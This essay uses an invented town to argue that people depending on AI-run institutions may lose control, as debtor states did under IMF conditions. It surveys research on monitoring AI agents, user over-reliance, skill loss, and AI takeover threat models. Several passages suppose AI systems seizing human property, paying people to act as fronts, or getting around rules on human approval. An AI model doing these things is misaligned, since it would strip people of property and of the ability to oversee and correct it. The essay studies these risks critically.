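Each year, the insurer in the example publishes a list of repairs and the price of cover for towns that complete them. It never tells the council how to vote, but the council then passes a budget that includes the repairs, just as finance ministers signed Letters of Intent in their own names. If voters replace all nine councillors, the new ones receive the same list. Mkandawire called African governments in the 1990s "choiceless democracies", and the phrase would describe most of the town's budget fairly well.

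Some of the terms on which countries get AI already come from abroad. An opinion article published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, argues that when countries in the Global South adopt American AI systems, they also take on decisions about which suppliers count as trusted, what uses are allowed and where data must go. According to the article, others made those decisions earlier, in contracts and diplomatic talks in which these countries had no voice. The article calls this "algorithmic governance dependence".

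Ordinary users are in a similar position, since they accept a company's terms of use or go without the service. But people at the company wrote those terms. So far, it is mostly human-run firms and governments that hold this power over those who need their products. Such terms would become evidence for the parallel if AI systems also began to decide them.

A few organisations have started to give AI formal roles in making decisions. *Uzbekistan as a Pilot Jurisdiction for AI Governance in International Arbitration* (Omonov and Ibadullaev, 2026) reports that the American Arbitration Association, a private body that settles commercial disputes, is testing an AI arbitrator in selected construction cases. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, gave an AI system called Diella the title of minister and said it would take over decisions on public tenders. The announcement is weak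 evidence of who makes those decisions in practice. The arbitration trial may be more informative, because arbitration can change the value of a legal right without removing it. Suppose the town's contract with its contractor sends all disputes to an AI arbitrator. The town keeps its legal standing, but it has agreed in advance not to take those disputes to an ordinary court.

### The cost of refusing

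Suppose the council wants to spend the $4 million on buses instead of repairs. The insurer cancels its cover, and the only other insurer willing to take the town charges $2.5 million more. If that were the whole cost, refusing to make the repairs would still leave the town $1.5 million better off.

But the lender and the contractor check the insurer's rating before they set their prices. The town has $20 million of loans to renew this year, and the interest rate on them rises from 4 to 9 percent. The contractor adds $2 million to its fee.

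| Effect of refusing the repairs, $ million in the first year | Suppliers decide separately | Suppliers use the insurer's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Money not spent on repairs | +4.0 | +4.0 |
| Higher insurance premium | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Higher interest | 0 | −1.0 |
| Higher contractor's fee | 0 | −2.0 |
| Net result | +1.5 | −1.5 |

The link between the suppliers worsens the town's alternatives to accepting the terms, so a refusal that would have been worthwhile no longer is. The suppliers do not have to conspire. They can rely on the insurer's rating because checking it takes less work than inspecting the drains. Creditor governments relied on the IMF's judgement for a similar reason.

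Kulveit and colleagues expect refusal to put institutions at a competitive disadvantage too. A firm that insisted on human approval of every decision would move more slowly than its rivals and might fail. They compare what individuals may face to dealing with the legal system, where nobody has to hire a lawyer but going to court without one is often a bad idea.

There are early signs of this pressure at Anthropic. As its AI agents do more, people can check less of their work directly. Automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work for further examination each week, and about 50 of those go to human reviewers, IT之家 reports. The staff's picture of what the agents do therefore depends heavily on other AI systems, though more human reading might add little if the monitors are good at selecting the transcripts that matter most. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding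 the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it would expect its figures to change if there were coordination on slowing frontier AI, which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for. A company that slowed down alone would risk falling behind its competitors, the sort of penalty Kulveit and colleagues have in mind.

Weaker parties can refuse terms more easily if they prepare together. After the oil crisis of 1973, industrial countries founded the International Energy Agency, whose members agreed to hold emergency oil reserves and act jointly if supplies failed. The essay in Just Security proposes similar agreements to guarantee access to AI. The invented town could join its neighbours in a mutual insurance fund, which would protect it as large dollar reserves protected South Korea after 1997.

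Chatbot users, by contrast, sometimes hand over decisions that they could keep without penalty. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated tools to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for exchanges that could lead people to form false beliefs, make value judgements that were not really their own, or act against their values. Over 50 to 100 exchanges, some users asked for complete romantic messages and for advice on when to send them, and appeared to use the text almost unchanged. Others treated the chatbot as an authority and asked its permission for everyday decisions.

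The most common severe risk, that of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But users approved of conversations with a moderate or severe risk more often than average, and such conversations became more common in user feedback to Anthropic between late 2024 and late 2025. The cause is unclear, and the mix of people sending feedback may have changed over that period. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, and the other two had co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*.

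A government that wanted the IMF's conditions also accepted them without pressure, usually to overcome opposition at home. The chatbot users seem to have wanted relief from making decisions. Some regretted it later. Sharma and colleagues describe a pattern in which people sent an AI-drafted message and then felt that "it wasn't me".

### Skills lost through disuse

When the town signed with its contractor, it had an engineer, two accountants and a team that knew where the old pipes ran. The contractor's systems did this work better, so the council did not replace the staff when they retired. Fifteen years later, the contractor asks for $20 million instead of $17 million. Nobody at the town hall can tell whether this is fair, and the maintenance records are in the contractor's software. The council could ask another AI system, whose advice might well be good, but no councillor could check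 it.

Donors hired economists away from African ministries at many times their government pay. The town loses its skills less visibly, because it trains fewer people. Kulveit and colleagues call this "anticipatory disinvestment". If students expect AI to do an engineer's job in ten years, fewer will study engineering now, and employers will spend less on training them. The shortage of engineers then becomes another reason to use AI, even if the forecast overestimated what AI could do.

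People can lose a skill without losing control. Sharma and colleagues give the example of sailors who can no longer navigate by the stars because they have satellite navigation. They still choose where to go. The loss matters when people need the skill to understand their situation, judge it or act on their own values. By that standard, the town needs someone who can judge the contractor's price, even if nobody there knows how to lay pipes.

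Few studies have yet measured lost skills directly. One, by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025, examined Polish clinics that had introduced an AI tool to help doctors spot bowel growths that can turn into cancer. In examinations without the tool, doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4 percent of patients before the clinics adopted it and in 22.4 percent afterwards. The doctors may have come to rely on the AI's prompts, but the study was not a randomised trial, so differences in patients or workload between the two periods could explain some of the fall.

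Evidence from programming points the other way. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding tool between October 2025 and April 2026. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. The more a person knew about the subject, the more work Claude did for each instruction, which gives people a good reason to keep learning.

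The IMF said its programmes had roughly the same division of labour before structural conditions spread, with the Fund setting the totals and the government choosing the means. With Claude, the person sets the goals and Claude, the stronger party on technique, chooses the means, which leaves the person in a much better position than a debtor. It is less certain how long this will last, because the 26 percent estimate, made a few months after those sessions, counts work in which people mainly supervise.

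Individuals and businesses also use AI differently. In January 2026 Anthropic's Economic Index reported that in just over half of conversations in the company's consumer chatbot, people were learning, getting feedback or working through a task with Claude. It found that most use through software that businesses and developers connect directly to the company's models was automated. Individuals may therefore keep practising for some time while the institutions they deal with hand over whole tasks to AI. The invented town would then have many residents skilled at using AI, but still no one on its staff who could run the waterworks.

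## Where people under AI would differ from debtor states

Unlike Zambia and Mozambique, the invented town might be protected by AI systems built to serve it, by its residents' shares in its suppliers, or by being able to find other suppliers. But debtor governments could often evade their lenders' conditions, and the lenders often needed their cooperation. People who depend on AI-run institutions may have neither advantage.

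### AI systems built to serve people

The IMF lent its members' money and had to protect it, so it could not simply do what a borrower wanted. A company can train an AI system to help whoever uses it, and has commercial reasons to, since few customers would pay for an assistant that worked against them.

In the town, however, the lender's AI works for the lender. If it follows its instructions perfectly, the town gets the same terms as before. A comment on the essay *On Owning Galaxies* suggests that future AI may well be aligned as it is now, meaning it follows its maker's specification in the spirit the maker intended. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that people could lose control even if no AI system disobeyed or misunderstood anyone.

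Debtor states' finance ministries had far fewer economists than the lenders they negotiated with, but the town could use an AI system that worked only for its council. The system could read the insurer's contract overnight and draft a counter-offer. That would make the talks more equal, although the town would still need insurance.

An AI system that serves people's wishes may also change those wishes. In *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens*, Jan Kulveit, who led the work on gradual disempowerment, compares people to a five-year-old. Parents can change what a child wants by coercion or manipulation, but often they only have to point out consequences or offer a new experience. The law protects children from some kinds of influence, and Kulveit thinks adults may need similar protection from far more capable AI. Just as lenders had little need to threaten Ugandan officials who already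 shared their views, an AI adviser that had shaped its user's wishes would have little need to threaten the user.

### Owning the AI-run institutions

Borrowing countries owned part of the IMF but had few votes. People might own much more of the AI-run economy, directly or through pension funds. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects to the argument for economic disempowerment on the grounds that some people would still own capital and earn a large income from it after wages had disappeared. But it expects only a small fraction of people to be in that position.

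In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), Beren Millidge argues that even the owners of capital would lose control. Europe's landed aristocrats entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the capital and control of the government. Within one or two centuries they had at most a minor role, and in many countries this happened without a revolution. Land mattered less than factories and railways, and most of the growth went to new firms in which the old owners had no stake. Index funds may not solve this problem, because they leave out most young private companies.

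Small losses of ownership can compound into large ones. Suppose people own the whole economy at first, and in each round of growth they keep a fraction k of their previous share while new AI owners get the rest. After n rounds, people own kⁿ of the economy. If k is 99 percent, their share falls to half after 69 rounds. If k is 50 percent, it falls to about 3 percent after five rounds. If the economy also tripled in each of those five rounds, people would be 7.6 times richer than at the start, even though they owned so little of it.

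This calculation assumes that none of the money returns to people, but governments could tax the new owners, and people could buy shares in their firms. AI systems also currently have no general right to own property, so the income from their work goes to people and companies.

Millidge's other objection applies even if people keep all the shares. Shareholders know much less about a company than its managers do and rarely overrule them. This gap in knowledge would grow if AI systems managed the company faster than people could follow. A resident with a few shares in the town's insurer would have about as little say over the list of repairs as Burundi had over IMF policy.

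### Changing to another provider

In the 1980s a government that disliked the IMF's terms could seldom borrow elsewhere, but AI users already have a choice. The newsletter Interconnects counts four substantive providers of closed models, which customers can use only through the provider's service. The market for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, is far more crowded.

Open models have come close to closed ones. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up?* compares the two based on four tests. The early open model Llama-2 scored about half as high as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, but by December 2024 the open model DeepSeek V3 was within two points of OpenAI's GPT-4o.

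Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the gap between open and closed models in days. On December 3, 2026, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released the model's files on November 4, and it grew each day without a better open model. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group with its own index, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. Raschka notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private, so open models may be further behind what the companies themselves use.

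A model three months behind would be good enough for much of what the town needs. Suppose the council wants to check the contractor's demand for $20 million against 10,000 pages of maintenance records. At about 500 tokens (short pieces of text) per page, that is 5 million tokens. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) lists Moonshot's price as $2 per million input tokens, half the price of Claude Opus 5.5, so reading the records would cost about $10. The council could put the same question to several companies' models and investigate where the answers differed. It would still have to get the records out of the contractor's software.

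Money is therefore not the main obstacle to getting advice, but running a top model independently takes far more resources. Shen (2026) reports in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* that the earlier Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up a model. Even at half a byte each, they would fill 1.4 terabytes, the memory of almost 90 ordinary laptops. Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot itself ran short of computing power and stopped taking new subscribers three days after presenting K3.

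Most people will therefore rent even an open model from a company with enough computers to run it. They can change companies, though, and the developer cannot take back a model that others have downloaded. A government in an IMF programme had no such protection, because the Fund could withhold the next instalment of its loan.

A town needs a loan, flood insurance and running water, and an AI model cannot pay for a flooded library. Competition among AI developers would help only if it also led to competition among lenders and insurers, which it might do if cheap AI made it easier to start an insurance company. But if every insurer used the same rating of the town's drains, the council could be offered the same price by all of them, even if it had ten AI systems to choose from.

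### How strong AI would have to be

Debtor states lost influence over policy but continued to exist. Some accounts of AI takeover, in which AI systems seize power, predict far worse for people. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the Oxford philosopher Adam Bales (2024) asks what conditions would have to hold for such predictions to come true.

Bales separates three kinds of loss. In domination, AI systems have illegitimate power over people. In incapacitation, people can no longer get what they need for a good life, such as food, shelter and company. In disenfranchisement, humanity loses its influence over where civilisation goes. AI systems could become powerful without causing any of these, because one party can become more capable without making another less so. For example, a researcher who cures cancer may become rich while improving everyone else's health.

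Severe incapacitation and disenfranchisement become likely only under much stronger assumptions. One is that AI systems have open-ended goals. A system asked to judge one share purchase in the next minute has little use for the world's resources, but one with the goal of making as much money as possible, forever, might seek all of them. Another is that people have too little control over such goals to keep them compatible with human welfare.

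The case for AI actively controlling people requires further assumptions. The AI would have to be strong enough to control people but not too strong, because a very strong system might gain nothing from human work and face no threat from human resistance. Bales calls this middle range the "Goldilocks zone". Force would also have to serve the AI better than trade, even though war is risky for the stronger side too and people would have AI systems of their own.

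In 2024, Bales considered the arguments for these claims speculative. AI has become much more capable since then, which strengthens the claims about ability but is weaker evidence about what AI systems would want.

The argument is a good reason not to assume the most extreme outcomes. It is less reassuring about whether people could end up like debtor states, since the lenders ruled nobody by force. Bales accepts that AI systems could gain power over people through trade, and mentions critics who accuse the IMF and the World Bank of doing this. The paper also sets aside the possibility that many systems with narrow goals, such as the town insurer's goal of paying for fewer floods, could together disempower people without any of them intending it.

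### Whether AI would respect human property

Powerful AI systems might leave people's property alone for their own reasons. In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), the economist Robin Hanson compares living among far more capable AIs to retiring abroad. Retirees have little work to offer, so they need neighbours who respect their property, whatever else those neighbours value. He thinks people could live comfortably on their savings if AIs settled disputes with people under the same law they used among themselves. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, he adds that even modest savings could support many descendants if property stayed secure.

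In *Might law save us from uncaring AI?*, Katja Grace was doubtful at first but became partly convinced that it could. Robbing a weak group usually takes a coalition, and two risks deter even uncaring members from forming one. The organisers could be punished before they have enough members, and once they succeed, each member has to worry about being the next victim.

Guive Assadi points out in *The case for AI property rights* that the other 49 American states could amend the constitution and take about $1 trillion of Alaskan wealth. He thinks they refrain mainly because nobody's property would look safe afterwards.

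Suppose ten AI systems own 100 units of property each and all people together own 50. If the ten seize human property and divide it equally, each gains 5 units. But each loses on average if the seizure raises its own risk of losing everything by more than five percentage points. By this logic, people are safer when they own a small part of the economy, because there is less to steal, unless they own something the AIs badly need.

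The deterrent fails if one AI system is stronger than all the others combined. Assadi gives a 5 to 10 percent chance of rapid self-improvement that might produce such a system. The deterrent could also fail if AIs coordinated so well that they no longer needed property rules, or agreed on rules that protected only AIs. Grace worries about a sharp legal line between people and AIs, because robbing everyone on one side might look like an exception that didn't threaten anyone on the other. Grace therefore favours one legal system for both, and a wide variety of AIs and human-machine mixtures to blur the line.

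Some writers would give AIs rights so that the AIs have something to lose. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein propose that AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. They argue that under present law people and AIs would each do best to disable the other permanently, and that regular trade would give both sides a reason not to. They assume that AIs will want to buy human labour, which Guive Assadi's argument does not require. In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, a 2026 AXRP podcast interview, Assadi limits the proposal to future AIs with lasting goals of their own.

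Kulveit replies that economists too easily take property for granted. Owning something often means that a government or company has an entry in a database, and that a state is willing to enforce it. Many despotic governments have stopped enforcing such claims. Hanson and Grace explain why powerful AIs might want enforcement, but they say less about who would write the laws on tax, land and inheritance, which can reduce the value of property without anyone stealing it.

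The history of states shows that a legal order can protect members too weak to protect themselves. After decolonisation, many weak new countries stayed independent because other governments recognised them, and those governments had their own reasons to want borders respected. But recognition protected the new countries' legal sovereignty without doing much to protect their control over policy. AI-run institutions could likewise respect everyone's property rights while setting the price of water, credit and insurance.

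### Evasion under close monitoring

Debtor governments could often ignore conditions they had signed because lenders saw little of what happened outside the capital, as with Uganda's school grants. The town's insurer could put sensors in the drains and check every repair bill on the day the town paid it.

An AI-run lender might also be harder to persuade. In the earlier loan instalment example, the lender paid a government that had broken its promise, and the government got 5. Under an automatic contract that stopped the payment and that no official could override, the government would have reformed and got 2. People dealing with an AI-run lender would lose the same kind of leeway.

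An institution that knows more about its customers can also charge them more. Millidge observes that feudal landlords could take almost everything a tenant produced because they knew what each field yielded, but they could not judge the value of a factory site nearly as well. Suppose three towns would pay at most $2 million, $4 million and $6 million for insurance. An insurer that did not know these limits would earn the most by charging $4 million. Two towns would buy, and the one willing to pay $6 million would keep a benefit of $2 million. An insurer that knew the limits could charge each town its maximum, collecting $12 million instead of $8 million and leaving all three with no benefit.

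Information can help the weaker side too. An insurer with good data could distinguish a town that skipped its repairs from one that a storm had delayed. Ugandan parents got their schools' money once newspapers printed the amounts, and residents with their own AI systems could check on suppliers in the same way. But the law will probably have to keep some information from institutions if the people who deal with them are to have anything like the debtor governments' room for evasion.

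### Creditors who needed their debtors

Debtor states had some bargaining power because they could stop repaying, as Zambia did in 1987, and some had votes or military bases that rich countries wanted. The town has part of this power because it owes its lender money. A household that rents its home and pays for its services in advance has much less to withhold.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues in *Give AIs a stake in the future* that people will start in a strong bargaining position, because they own the chips, capital and factories, and early AI systems will still struggle with physical work. AI-run companies could build everything themselves in a desert, but they would grow faster by leasing car plants and buying electricity from people. Patel expects companies that cooperate in this way to outcompete those that don't, provided the terms are not too onerous.

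This is a good argument about the early years, but each new factory AI-run companies build for themselves makes the human ones less valuable to them. People who want lasting guarantees therefore have reason to bargain early. Elected governments could also make companies depend on public approval for much longer, though that assumes voters still control the governments.

Bales's point is that very strong AI systems would have little reason to control people if they gained nothing from people and had nothing to fear from them. But they would then also have little reason to offer people anything, even though the town would still need its loan.

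### Allies outside the system

The Jubilee campaign helped debtor countries because its supporters could vote in the creditor countries. At first, voters in countries with large AI companies might similarly press for better terms for everyone else, as might the companies' staff and shareholders. But if people everywhere lost influence together, no unaffected group of people would have power over the institutions setting the terms, and only AI systems could fill that role.

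Patel thinks it is naive to rely on AIs' goodwill. To secure a deal with China, Peru would look for terms that rewarded China for keeping the deal and punished it for breaking it, rather than try to make Xi Jinping and every later Chinese leader love Peru. A commenter on the essay replies that making AIs care about people still seems an obviously good idea.

The debt campaign gives both of them some support. Many of its members acted for strangers, against their own governments' financial claims. But the relief cost the American government little. Goodwill might similarly keep people fed and housed if that took a tiny part of an AI economy's output. It is less likely to make AI systems return control over something they wanted to keep.

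### Recovery after a bad decade

Zambia gained more freedom of action when copper prices rose again after 2003. A fall in demand for human work might last much longer than the copper slump did. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an essay that later became part of Drago and Laine's series, argues that AI able to replace labour would also entrench those who already held power.

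Economists' standard reason for optimism is comparative advantage, which implies that people would have work even if AI did everything better. A surgeon who types faster than any secretary still hires one, because typing would take time away from operating. Kulveit replies that a busy AI system can start another copy of itself. If the copy does an hour's typing for one cent, an employer has no reason to pay a person more than that, so the theory would still be correct but nobody could live on the wage.

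Some work may survive because customers want a person to do it. A comment on Kulveit's essay gives the example of artists, who still pay live models although photographs are easy to find. There would have to be a great many such jobs to replace most wages. People who owned shares in the growing firms could also recover, as a country does when its export prices rise. Who owns shares would therefore matter more than ownership did for debtor states, most of which still had something other countries wanted to buy.

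### Proposals for keeping human influence

*Gradual Disempowerment* proposes several protections but acknowledges that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. The proposals below address different steps in it.

Wider ownership would address the first step, in which people depend on institutions that no longer need them. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) compares ways of sharing the wealth from AI that could do most human work. The table lists them from the least control to the most.

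| Scheme | What people control |
|---|---|
| Universal basic income | Only their votes for the politicians who tax and regulate firms |
| Sovereign wealth fund | The same, plus a government that votes as a shareholder and collects dividends wherever a firm moves |
| Universal basic capital | Their own shares, with the votes and dividends |
| Universal basic capital with kill switches | Their own shares, plus a device that can shut down some of the equipment |

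The main objection to a basic income is still that the state could stop paying it, although Trammell and Ho think this worry may be too fatalistic. Shares would be harder to take away, but small shareholders have little say in how a company is run. Kill switches would replace the power to strike by letting people stop machines, as workers can now stop work. Trammell and Ho offer them mainly as an illustration and warn of immense risks. For example, one angry owner might be able to switch off part of a hospital's power supply.

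A tax on AI revenue could pay for any of these schemes. Mowshowitz supports the idea but asks how a tax office would identify such revenue once most people worked under AI direction.

Rules requiring human approval of important decisions address the second step, the terms attached to a service. Kulveit and colleagues propose them along with limits on what AI systems may own. Mowshowitz objects that countries without such rules would outcompete the rest, and that AI systems could pay people to act as fronts. Officials might also approve whatever they were shown, either because they could not follow it or because slow reviewers lost their jobs. Parliaments in debtor countries had the same trouble with budgets that ministers had already settled with the IMF.

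Open models, and AI delegates that would negotiate on a person's behalf, could make bad offers easier to refuse. Delegates for a hundred towns could compare terms and jointly reject an insurer's list that no single council could refuse alone. The main objection to open models is that nobody can withdraw a dangerous one, although users are protected by the fact that their models can't be withdrawn. Mowshowitz thinks that releasing the files of AI far more capable than people, with no rules on its use, would certainly end badly. As for delegates, a council that cannot judge the contractor's AI may not be able to judge its own.

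Kulveit and colleagues suggest slowing the loss of skills by requiring AI systems in fields such as law and science to produce work that people can understand. Mowshowitz expects this to become increasingly expensive, and AI systems to find ways around it. It would be cheap in some places. The town could hire an engineer for $120,000 a year, or 0.3 percent of its budget, who could tell the council whether the contractor's price was reasonable. A firm that had to wait for a person to understand each decision would lose much more.

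Two further proposals contradict each other. Millidge wants to prevent the growth of AI populations that can copy themselves, trade and earn their own living, so that only people pursue long-term plans. This would stop AIs from gradually acquiring the economy. Assadi wants to let future AIs own property, so that they have a reason to defend everyone's. The objection to Millidge's plan is that one country could break the ban and gain the growth the others had given up, while its AIs would have no stake in the law. Assadi's plan could let AIs buy up the economy legally. Much depends on whether governments could enforce a ban. If they could, giving AIs property would create competitors that people could have avoided. If they couldn't, such AIs would exist anyway, and people would be safer if the AIs had property to lose.
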